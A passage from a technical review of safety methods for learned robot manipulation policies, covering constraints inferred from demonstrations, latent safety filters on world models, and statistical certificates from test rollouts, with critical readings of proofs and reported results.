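| GAIL with barrier | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
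| MPAIL with barrier | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The planning version is more convincing because it avoided the obstacles and usually reached the goal. But twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of almost 14%. Training also enforces the barrier condition only through penalties on sampled states, which does not prove that the learned h is a valid barrier. Like Yang and Sibai's tests, these did not involve a robot arm.

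### Which imperfections do the damage

Inefficient demonstrations do little harm to methods that use only the states the demonstrators visited. For methods based on the shortcut argument, inefficiency is harmless up to the chosen δ but creates false constraints beyond it. Noise that shakes the robot without causing a violation can help, because it widens the region the demonstrations cover.

Gaps in coverage make most of these methods too cautious. An engineer is likely to notice this, because the robot avoids actions that are obviously safe. In Yang and Sibai's comparison, for example, the point robot had a success rate of 10%.

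Unsafe demonstrations are much harder to notice. Chou and colleagues' method can detect them if the demonstrators disagree. Suppose one person steers around a glass and another goes straight and brushes it. The detour implies that some cell on the straight line is unsafe, but the straight path implies that they are all safe. No labelling fits both, so the program has no solution and the engineer knows something is wrong. If everyone brushes the glass, the demonstrations don't conflict and the method misses the error.

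Neural methods compromise between conflicting examples without flagging the conflict, so a modest change in the demonstrators' habits can remove a constraint unnoticed. In Yang and Sibai's method, suppose that every run of the reference controller touches the glass, and so does a fraction p of an equal number of demonstrations. The training loss at that state is proportional to (1 − c)² + p(1 + c)², which is smallest at c = (1 − p)/(1 + p). With a threshold of 0.6, the contact still counts as unsafe if 20% of the demonstrations touch the glass (c = 0.67), but counts as safe if 30% do (c = 0.54). This calculation fits only the first round of training, because the reference controller's filter later steers it away from the glass.

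A partial remedy is to keep writing by hand the constraints that people know how to specify. Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest, but do not test, using the smaller of a hand-written barrier and a learned one. The combined barrier is non-negative only where both are, so careless demonstrations could no longer erase the rule about the glasses, but they could still corrupt the learned part, which covers the harms that nobody knew how to specify.

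## Safe sets learned from camera images

Someone who can't write a formula for spilling can still recognise a spill in a photograph. Latent safety filters therefore rely on people to label camera images as failures or non-failures, and a learning algorithm works out which earlier situations make a failure unavoidable. Unsafe demonstrations are valuable here because the spills are labelled. In methods that assume everything the demonstrators did was allowed, such demonstrations can erase a constraint.

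These filters also suit policies that take images as input, because they don't need measured object positions or a hand-written model of liquids or cloth. They use trained networks instead, and nobody can bound those networks' errors in advance.

### From an image to an override

A latent safety filter works in five steps:

1. An encoder network compresses the camera images, usually together with the position of the robot's hand, into a list of numbers z called the latent state.
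2. A world model f predicts the next latent state, f(z, a), after an action a. Engineers train it on recordings of the robot, including failures and random movements.
3. People label the recorded images. From these labels a classifier learns a margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
4. A learning algorithm computes a value V(z), which is the worst margin the robot will meet from now on if it always takes the safest action.
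5. While the robot works, the filter computes the value of the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If this value is below a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead.

The value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good result later can offset a spill now. Taking the minimum instead of the sum prevents this, as a hard constraint requires.

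Suppose the robot is swinging a full bottle towards a tray. It can keep swinging or slow down, and the table gives the best margins it can achieve after each choice. Assume nothing worse happens later.

| Action now | Margin now | One step later | Two steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep swinging | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Slow down | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The calculation runs backwards from the last column. If the robot keeps swinging, the value one step later is min(0.5, −0.2) = −0.2. If it slows down, the value is min(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6. The value now is min(0.8, max(−0.2, 0.6)) = 0.6, so the robot can still avoid a spill. If the policy proposes to keep swinging, the filter computes −0.2 for that action and overrides it. A filter that checked only the next margin, 0.5, would have allowed the action.

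With an exact solution, the states where V is at least zero form the largest control-invariant set that contains no failure states. Nobody can compute this solution in practice, because latent states often have more than 500 dimensions and the computation required grows exponentially with dimension. Researchers instead use reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions. A critic network estimates Q(z, a), the value after taking action a, and the safety policy learns to choose the action with the highest Q.

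Training also replaces the equation with a discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, which makes the equation easier to solve but makes distant failures look less serious. If the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure with margin −1, the value k steps before the failure is 1 − 2γᵏ. This value is positive more than 138 steps before the failure with γ = 0.995, and seven or more steps before it with γ = 0.9, even though the failure is already unavoidable.

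The labels also depend on failures being visible in the images. Spilled wine on a table usually is, but excessive force on a hand often isn't, because a firm push and a light touch can look the same.

### Lifting an open bag

The original latent safety filters switch completely to the safety policy when the value is low. This policy was never trained to do the task, so the robot may stop making progress. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, present LatentCBF, which makes smaller corrections. It chooses the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies

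Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α·(V(z) − ε)

where ε is a small margin for learning errors and α is between 0 and 1. This is a step-by-step version of the barrier condition. If V is 0.6, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85, the chosen action must have a Q of at least about 0.52. The filter can check 7,600 candidate actions in about 10 ms, and it uses the safety policy's action if none of them passes.

A barrier-style filter must distinguish slightly risky actions from slightly safer ones, which ordinary latent filters do badly. Their margin comes from a classifier whose output jumps from positive to negative at the edge of failure, so the value is almost flat everywhere else. Nakamura and colleagues add a training penalty that makes the margin change gradually. They also noticed that the critic learns mainly from the safety policy's cautious movements and has few examples of lifting, so they fill half of its training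 data with the task policy's actions.

A theorem supports the smoother margin. Let L_ℓ be the steepness of the margin, and let L_f be the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two states. The steepness of the value is then at most

L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}

provided that γL_f is less than 1. With their γ of 0.995, L_f must be below about 1.005, so no step may push two states apart by more than half a percent. Contact between a gripper and a bag will often do that. Nakamura and colleagues accept that the assumptions may fail in a world model's latent space and use the theorem as a reason to smooth the margin, which is about as much as it can support.

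They tested the filter on a Franka arm that had to lift an open bag of small sweets without spilling any. The task policy was a diffusion policy trained on 215 teleoperated demonstrations, which deliberately included both bad grasps at the closed end of the bag and good ones at the open end. The world model was trained on a separate set of 735 recordings. They ran each filter 20 times from each of three starting arrangements. The policy always grasped badly from one, always grasped well from another, and sometimes grasped badly and sometimes well from the third. The table gives the share of safe lifts for each arrangement and the overall share of spills.

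| Filter | Bad grasps | Good grasps | Mixed grasps | Spills overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 15% | 62% |
| Switch to safety policy | 10% | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| LatentCBF without the smooth margin | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| LatentCBF | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF raised the overall rate of safe lifts, from 38% to 80%. Sixty rollouts without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of almost 5%.

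LatentCBF's results are weakest in the mixed arrangement. The robot stalled in 12 of the 20 rollouts, keeping the candy in the bag but leaving the bag on the table. Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter sometimes moved the robot out of the policy's training distribution, like the barrier filters that pushed arms off their paths.

In a separate test, the robot was given a fixed, unsafe diagonal path for lifting the bag. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion, so the robot slid the bag along the table instead. With the version whose critic had learned only from the safety policy, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of rollouts. Nakamura and colleagues state that they cannot formally guarantee safety because their method relies on learned components.

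### A constraint supplied as a picture

A filter like LatentCBF enforces only the constraint its labels describe. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint while the robot is in use by supplying a photograph of the unwanted result. The margin is then the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and that of the photograph. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the critic learns to handle many constraints.

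The world model's own features are a poor measure of similarity. In a simulated driving task, a filter based on them averaged 76% accuracy over safe and unsafe states. Adding a network trained to match the features to real distances raised this to 94%. Training that network requires labelled distances, which are more work to provide than yes-or-no labels.

On a real table, a Franka arm swept small objects towards areas that the photographs marked as forbidden. Over 30 replayed sweeps, the objects were closer than the threshold in less than 2% of states. This is a good result for a constraint chosen on the spot, but a hard constraint allows no such states.

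Agrawal and colleagues set the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses held-out examples, so that the similarity measure detects at least 90% of failures like those examples. The filter compares this threshold with V, but the calibration doesn't cover errors in V, which they assume are small. They also expect the filter to work only for photographs like the images in the world model's training data, so it may not work with a picture of spilled wine if the robot has only swept chocolates.

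### An execution guarantee

*To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed et al.) defines a policy as having an execution guarantee on a set S if the policy achieves its maximum attainable success rate when it starts in S. The method uses neither failure labels nor a world model. In the experiments, the maximum is the best success rate observed in ordinary test rollouts. A policy that never does better than 60% can therefore satisfy the definition while failing 40% of the time, and the definition does not address harm.

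The set S contains robot poses from which the goal is visible and recognisable. The goal counts as recognisable if the policy's image encoder produces features similar to those from the demonstrations. To find such poses, Ahmed and colleagues perturb the demonstrated ones and render the camera view from each. They score each view for visibility and recognisability, then combine the two scores into a function h that is positive inside S.

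They then use a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. A system stays in a set if, at every point on the boundary, its velocity points inwards or along the boundary. With h as above, this means

∇h(x)·ẋ ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

Ahmed and colleagues assume that the arm can move in any direction, so a suitable velocity exists at every boundary point where h has a nonzero gradient. This shows that some controller can keep the robot in S.

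They then conclude that a robot that stays in S will reach its goal. This doesn't follow, because a robot that stands still also stays in S. Seeing and recognising the goal probably makes success more likely, but no step in the argument derives success from it.

The program for the recovery controller has a different problem. In the version of the paper available in May 2026, the controller picks the velocity u closest to the policy's, subject to

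∇h(x)·u ≤ α·h(x)

The printed condition limits how fast h may rise. To keep the robot in S, the program must limit how fast h may fall, so the condition should be ∇h(x)·u ≥ −α·h(x). At the boundary, where h is zero, the printed condition permits every outward movement and forbids every inward one. The same inequality appears in the algorithm listing. The sign error may be only in the text, because the recovery controller did help in the experiments, but the program as printed doesn't enforce the guarantee.

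On a real Franka arm, recovery raised the success rate of one diffusion policy from about 60% to 87%. This is a useful improvement, but it also means that the earlier "maximum" was not the maximum. If the controller did keep the robot in S, the remaining failures contradict the claim that staying in S is enough to reach the goal.

### An empirical safe set from a digital twin

In a later paper, *TAIL-Safe*, two of the same researchers make a more modest claim (Ahmed and Begum, 2026). They call their safe set empirical and say explicitly that they do not claim formal control invariance.

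They keep the scores for visibility and recognisability and add one for graspability, which measures how well the gripper's pose matches a good grasp. A network changes the weights of the scores as the task progresses. Visibility matters while the arm approaches, for example, but the gripper inevitably blocks the view when it closes. The result is a single score h(s, a) for each state s and action a. Another network then learns

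Q(s, a) = min{h(s, a), γ·Q(s′, π(s′))}

where s′ is the next state and π is the cloned policy. Unlike the safety Bellman equation, this one has no maximum over actions. Q is the worst future score if the robot keeps following its own policy, so a state can count as unsafe even though a better controller could rescue the robot from it.

Learning Q requires many failures, which are expensive on a real robot. Ahmed and Begum therefore built a digital twin with Gaussian splatting, a technique that represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs and can render it from new viewpoints. The twin takes 100 photographs and about 20 minutes to make. They ran about 500 rollouts per task in the twin, moving and rotating the objects and adding noise, and about 40% failed.

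If Q is negative for a proposed action, the filter changes the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. The paper includes a proposition that each step raises Q by at least a fixed amount when the gradient isn't zero. The proof needs a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, but the paper limits only the gradient's size. Even if the proof were fixed, the proposition would guarantee only that the network's output increases, which doesn't establish that the robot is safe.

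Ahmed and Begum state the operating range clearly. Objects may be up to 5 cm and 30° from their demonstrated poses, and they must remain visible. Within that range, they ran 50 rollouts per condition on a real Franka arm:

| Task | Policy alone | With TAIL-Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a candy | 25% | 100% |
| Put it in a bowl | 20% | 100% |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance, but at least one reported figure is imprecise, because 25% of 50 rollouts is not a whole number. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

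Some of the other evidence is weaker. The paper reports 99.3% accuracy for the network that weights the scores, measured on 270 rollouts, 152 of them safe. The training set had the same counts, so this may be accuracy on the training data. The twin also models contact somewhat too favorably, predicting success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

All three scores concern the object the robot has to grasp. In the bottle task, a perfectly aimed grasp that knocks over the glass next to the bottle could score well on each. Engineers can add other criteria to h, but then they have to specify the harm again.

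### What the encoder leaves out

If a safe scene and an unsafe scene produce the same latent state, no filter that receives only the latent state and the action can distinguish them. It must either accept the unsafe action or refuse the safe one.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) showed that a safety filter based on a world model's latent state can miss an obstacle that is visible in the camera images. In the experiment, a simulated ball rolls through a maze that contains a block. The encoder receives images that show the block, along with the ball's position and speed. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The encoder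 had learned to predict the ball's motion without retaining information about the block.

They grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured the overlap, which is the share of safe examples in cells that also contain an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe example in the data must refuse every cell with an unsafe example, so it refuses at least that share of the safe examples. For example, if 45 of 100 safe pushes share a cell with an unsafe push, the filter must refuse at least those 45.

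Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels, setting each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. These trained filters can make different decisions within a cell, so they refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap does.

| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
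| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Training of the world model | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

The 2% target holds on average over all unsafe actions, most of which involve walls. For collisions caused by the block, the first filter missed more than seven times as many. Similarly, a filter in the bottle task could meet a target for collisions overall but miss many collisions with clear glass.

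The proposed remedy is the separate encoder, which learns from the safety labels alone while the planner keeps using the original world model. With a filter that uses this encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter. But 7% of the episodes ended in a collision, compared with 4% for the classifier on the finished world model, 1% for the jointly trained model and 48% without a filter. This comparison is hard to interpret because the two more cautious filters often stopped the ball before it could hit anything. The experiment involved only one simulated maze and no robot arm.

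A proof about latent states can still apply to the real robot if it leaves enough margin. Mootz and colleagues describe two margins that earlier theorems require. One grows with the world model's prediction error, and the other covers the differences between real scenes that share a latent state. If the same latent state can correspond to a 6 cm gap to the glass or a 1 cm gap, a certificate computed for the 6 cm scene needs at least 5 cm of margin. Calculating either margin requires the true state of the scene, which a camera-based filter doesn't have.

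### Confidently wrong predictions

Even if the latent state contains everything relevant, the world model may predict it wrongly. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as it did in the training data. One existing filter uses disagreement between several trained prediction networks as a warning. In the slippery zone, the networks were all wrong in the same way, so disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Similarly, Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of a cloned policy and found that disagreement between them predicted failures barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

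Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At each step they compare the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. The sizes of recent errors set a radius q, and the filter uses the lowest value within that radius of the next prediction ẑ:

V̄(ẑ) = min{V(z) : ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q}

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. An ordinary filter accepts the action, but the new filter overrides it if a state with a value of 0.1 lies within the radius. As the predictions improve, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

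They tested this on a Franka arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 runs across four filters. When the world model received images ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) old, the best of the three existing filters rescued half as many failing throws as the new one. The arm replayed recorded movements, so the test couldn't show whether a cloned policy would finish the task after an intervention. In a simulation where a diffusion policy carried a globe past a vase, the new filter left more rollouts unfinished when the world model's timing was wrong.

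The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. The limit is also weak with the settings from the hardware test. For a rollout of 150 steps, or ten seconds, the bound is about 56% of steps, with 75% confidence. The theorem assumes that the rollout resembles those used for calibration, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter's interventions can break this assumption. They describe the method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee.

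Comparing predictions with observations can't reveal an object that the encoder discards. If the latent state omits a glass, for example, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly while the arm moves towards the glass.

### Preparing for a bad outcome

Sometimes the images don't contain enough information to predict what will happen. When a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula, the egg may land properly or flip over, depending on how oily the spatula is. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* that ordinary latent filters average over the possible outcomes. If an action leads to a state with value 0.8 four times in five and to one with value −0.4 otherwise, the average is 0.56. The filter accepts the action, although one attempt in five leads to failure.

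Their method, LUCID, replaces the average with the worst plausible prediction:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ min over g in F(z, a) of E[V(z′)]}

Here z′ is the next latent state, g is a possible probability distribution for it, and F(z, a) is a set of plausible distributions. A distribution belongs to F(z, a) if it is close to the world model's prediction and gives little probability to latent states unlike the training data. During training, one network searches F(z, a) for the worst-case distribution while the safety policy learns to handle it.

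Seo and Bajcsy tested this in simulation, where an arm tilts one block to slide another onto a third. They varied the sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness without giving the robot these values. The table gives the results for a cloned diffusion policy.

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 42% |
| Average outcome | 56% | 40% |
| LUCID | 63% | 24% |
| LUCID without the limit on unfamiliar states | 0% | 11% |

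This kind of caution easily becomes excessive. In the last row, without the limit, the search finds physically impossible accidents, such as a block that falls off for no reason, and the filter rejects almost everything.

They also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 combinations of physical properties. Without a filter, only 10% avoided failure under all 20, compared with 77% with LUCID. A demonstration that was safe when recorded can therefore become unsafe if the object is slightly more slippery. LUCID hardly changed the success rate of these replays (33% without it and 34% with it), so many of the failures it prevented became unfinished tasks.

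LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% on a real Franka arm serving eggs. Seo and Bajcsy also used LUCID's worst-case predictions to choose among several actions sampled from a cloned policy, which raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

LUCID's accuracy depends heavily on the size of F. In tests on a simulated car with disturbed motion, LUCID classified 2% of safe states as unsafe and missed 7% of unsafe states. When Seo and Bajcsy doubled the permitted distance from the world model's prediction, LUCID classified 73% of safe states as unsafe. When they halved the distance, LUCID missed 27% of unsafe states. They use held-out recordings to set the distance, so a spatula much oilier than any in those recordings could produce outcomes outside F. Training also enforces the limits on F only through penalties, and the network that searches for the worst case may not find it.

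Hidden physical properties don't explain all the remaining failures. Seo and Bajcsy repeated the block experiment with fixed mass and friction, using newly trained models. With LUCID, the diffusion policy still failed in 25% of rollouts, almost the same rate as before. They attribute the uncertainty in this version to errors in the world model and to details the cameras can't resolve, such as a small difference in a block's angle.

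## Statistical certificates from test runs

A statistical certificate puts an upper limit on how often a robot violates a safety constraint. An engineer runs the finished robot many times, counts the rollouts that contain a violation, and calculates the limit from that count. This works even when nobody can bound the errors of the robot's networks in advance, as with a latent safety filter. It needs no model of the robot, the wine or the neural network, so it works for a large vision-language-action policy as easily as for a small controller. However, the certificate does not rule out violations, and it applies only to conditions like those of the test.

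### From a count to a bound

Suppose every rollout has the same unknown probability q of containing a violation, and no rollout affects another. The probability that n rollouts all pass is then (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 20%, 30 rollouts would all pass only about once in 800 tests, so a clean test is strong evidence that q is lower. If q were 5%, they would all pass in about one test in five, so a clean test hardly counts against it. The 95% upper bound is the q at which a clean test has a probability of exactly 5%:

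(1 − q)³⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the general version for k violations in n rollouts. The bound is the largest q at which k or fewer violations would still have a probability of at least δ:

Σ C(n, i)·qⁱ·(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ, summing over i from 0 to k

With δ = 0.05, one violation in 30 rollouts gives a bound of 14.9%.

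The bound is below the true rate only if the count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has a probability of less than δ. Together, such counts occur with probability less than δ, so the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for any n and q.

*CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned policies with an exact bound, warns that approximate intervals are badly overconfident when the failure rate is near zero. For example, after 30 rollouts without a failure, the textbook normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the robot can never fail.

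The table shows how many rollouts a test needs to establish a given violation rate with 95% confidence.

| Violation rate below | No violations | One violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At two minutes per rollout, including the time to put the glasses back, the 2,995 rollouts would take about 100 hours.

A finite test can't bring the bound down to zero, so it can't establish a hard constraint. A robot that carries 200 bottles a day with a violation rate of 0.1% hits a glass every five days on average. At 95% confidence, up to one test in twenty also gives a bound that is too low, and the data don't show which one. Some designers accept a tolerance from the start. *X-Safe* (2026), a filter for robot arms, is designed to keep the probability of a violation below a small chosen value.

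The bound applies to whole rollouts, so there is no need to multiply a small risk by 500 steps, as there is with a per-step limit.

### Bounds for cloned policies

This bound dates from 1934, but papers on cloned policies usually reported only a success rate from fewer than 50 rollouts. Other researchers had already put statistical bounds on learned policies. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) set out to bound the performance of cloned policies with as few rollouts as possible. Their method gives a lower bound on the success rate, and it works equally well if "success" means a rollout with no constraint violation.

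They use a tighter version of the bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes. This makes the error rate exactly the permitted 5%, whereas the ordinary bound is slightly too cautious. It is an odd choice for a hard constraint, and the ordinary bound is easier to defend. After 30 clean rollouts, a random number of 0.5 gives an upper bound of 7.4% on the violation rate, and any number above 0.95 gives a bound of zero. One in twenty sets of 30 clean rollouts would therefore "certify" that the robot never fails.

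Vincent and colleagues tested a diffusion policy that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. They added other objects and ran 50 real-world rollouts in each of two settings. The policy succeeded 38 times when none of the added objects was red, but only 4 times when one was. The 95% lower confidence bounds on the success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%.

Later work has mostly tried to compare policies with fewer rollouts. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced a sequential test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to partial-progress scores and needs up to 70% fewer rollouts than a fixed-size test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real rollouts with many simulated ones to bound real performance.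 Evaluation practice still lags behind these methods. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that measuring one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real rollouts, and notes that one large evaluation across seven institutions reported no confidence intervals.

### Ways to spoil the test

The basic bound requires the engineer to fix the number of rollouts in advance. Suppose a policy hits a glass in 10% of rollouts, and the engineer restarts the count after every collision until 30 rollouts in a row are clean. This always succeeds eventually, after 226 rollouts on average. The engineer then reports an upper bound of 9.5% on the collision rate, which is below the true rate of 10%. *Physical AI* makes the same point about stopping early, which is safe only with a sequential test designed for it.

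Picking the best of several policies causes a similar problem, because the winner may just have been lucky. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager prove that if an engineer computes a 95% bound for each of m policies and keeps the lowest, the confidence can fall to 0.95^m, which is 60% for ten policies. They correct for this by computing each bound at a higher confidence level, 1 − δ′, with δ′ = 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/m). For ten policies, this raises the bound after 30 clean rollouts from 9.5% to 16.1%. The same correction applies when choosing among ten settings of a filter's threshold. The engineer can instead choose first and then test the chosen version on new rollouts.

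### Conformal prediction

While a binomial bound limits how often something happens, conformal prediction limits how large an error is likely to be, such as the distance between a glass's camera-estimated position and its true position. A certificate like Moroncelli and Roveda's needs this limit on error for its margin.

For the bottle task, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. Here it is the position error in millimetres.
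2. Collect a calibration set of examples that nobody used for training. Suppose the engineer sets up 99 scenes and measures the error in each.
3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the permitted error rate. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 18 mm.
4. In the next scene, assume that the glass is within 18 mm of its estimated position.

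The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old scores and the new one is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95% probability. This argument makes no assumptions about the vision model or the shape of the error distribution. Scores from independent scenes under the same conditions are exchangeable, but the guarantee doesn't cover a frame from a different kitchen if the 99 old scores all came from a single video.

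A stricter error rate needs more data. With α = 0.001, the procedure gives no finite margin until the calibration set has 999 examples.

With a poor score, the guarantee would still hold, but the robot would refuse many good actions. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) applies conformal prediction to vision-language-action policies so that the robot declines to act if none of several sampled actions looks safe enough. When the samples came from perturbing the policy, scores taken from the policy's own internal signals failed because they measured the perturbation rather than the policy's uncertainty.

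### On average, or for this calibration set

The 95% in the bottle example is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The engineer has only one, and its scenes may have been unusually easy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) explains that for a fixed calibration set, the true coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 99 scenes and α = 0.05, the average coverage is 95%, but about one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below 91%, which means the error would exceed the margin more than 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

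Using a higher-ranked score as the margin gives a stronger guarantee, which holds with high confidence for the particular calibration set used. With 99 scenes, the 98th smallest error covers at least 95% of new scenes with 96% confidence. This guarantee is the right one for a safety case because the robot will use one calibration set for its whole working life. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formula for the same purpose, but it needs about 600 examples to give any margin at these coverage and confidence levels.

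Adaptive methods give a weaker average guarantee. They adjust the margin during operation, widening it after each error. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) proves that its computed safety bound fails on at most about a fraction α of steps in the long run. With α = 0.05, the bound could fail on 50 of 1,000 steps, and all 50 could occur while the bottle is next to the glass.

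### Certifying a policy together with its filter

Tabbara and colleagues' filter, like a latent safety filter, switches to a safety policy when a learned value is low. They use conformal prediction twice. First, they measure, over 10,000 simulated states, how much the value overestimates the margin that the safety policy achieves. They then subtract the conformal threshold from the value, so the safety policy takes over earlier.

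They acknowledge that this step has no valid guarantee on its own. When the filter takes over earlier, the robot visits different states, which aren't exchangeable with the calibration states. In a simulated highway overtaking task, they trained five filters and tested each in 50 rollouts. The unfiltered controller broke a rule in 46% of rollouts, and four of the filters reduced this to 2–8%. The fifth, which had the largest safety correction, only reduced it to 22%. They think it switched so early that its safety policy had to act in unfamiliar states.

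An ensemble of all five filters, in which the one with the highest corrected value acts, had violations in 4% of rollouts. It didn't beat the best single filter, but the bad filter barely affected it, which is useful if nobody knows in advance which filter is bad.

The second use of conformal prediction handles the changed states by testing the finished combination of controller and filter on whole rollouts. If k of N independent rollouts contain a violation, the theorem gives the probability of a safe rollout the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). The proof has a gap because it sets the conformal error rate α to (k + 1)/(N + 1), which depends on the observed count, while the conformal guarantee requires α to be chosen beforehand. The practical conclusion still holds because the 5% point of this Beta distribution is identical to the exact binomial bound, which has a sound proof of its own.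 For 30 clean rollouts, the lower bound on the probability of a safe rollout is 90.5%. For the ensemble's 2 violations in 50 rollouts, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 12%.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found much larger failures of calibrated margins. With the margin fixed at its calibrated value, the share of steps with a violation rose from 2.4% to 31.9% on a simulated walking robot and from 0% to 72.3% on a running one. The remedy is again to freeze the policy, the filter and the margin, and then test whole episodes. Any later training of the policy invalidates the certificate.

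### Error bounds inside a planner

Conformal bounds can also help the robot choose its motions. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a world model that predicts compressed camera images. The system plans directly with the model, so it has no cloned policy to certify, but the method shows that statistical bounds can be used inside a camera-based controller.

One method compares the model's predictions with recorded transitions and uses conformal prediction to find a region that contains the next error with high probability. A second network shapes this region, so it can be wide in directions where the model is often wrong and narrow elsewhere. In a plan of T steps, each error is allowed a δ/T chance of leaving its region, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. With δ = 0.1 and 20 steps, the chance per step is 0.5%, which requires at least 199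 calibration transitions.

The planner then computes a tube around the planned path, based on how these errors could accumulate and how its feedback would correct them. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids states that a learned classifier marks as violations and stays inside the region that the calibration data cover.

Nath and colleagues tested this in simulation with 35 starts and goals per task. A gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of rollouts without a violation.

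| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the constraint | 0% | 54% |
| Latent safety filter | 0% | 37% |
| Constraint without tubes | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Full method | 94% | 100% |

The tubes clearly matter, but even the violation-free rope result is compatible with a true violation rate of 8%, and the cube result with 17%. The planner also ran on a real rope, but without tubes or a safety constraint.

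The theorem guarantees less than the title suggests. It shows that the compressed states stay inside the tube with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Whether the tube is free of violations depends on the classifier, which has its own error rate. The theorem also assumes that prediction errors during planning are exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Nath and colleagues collect varied, randomised rollouts to support this assumption, but it is still a strong one, because a planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes, and some of those predictions are good only because the model is wrong.

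### PAC-Bayes bounds for imitation

An older approach trains the policy and certifies it on the same examples. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) does this using PAC-Bayes theory (PAC means "probably approximately correct"). The paper describes its method as the first attempt at generalization guarantees for cloned policies with rich sensor inputs.

Their network takes a short random vector as an extra input, and each vector gives a different policy. Cloning the demonstrations therefore produces a distribution over policies, P₀. Ren and colleagues then draw N new environments at random, such as mugs with different shapes, weights and positions, and adjust the distribution to P so that the policies fail less often in them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of environments,

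average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in the N environments + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The cost can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. KL(P‖P₀) measures how far the adjustment moved the distribution, so heavy tuning to the N environments weakens the guarantee. The bound covers an average over environments and policies, so it doesn't guarantee success with any particular mug.

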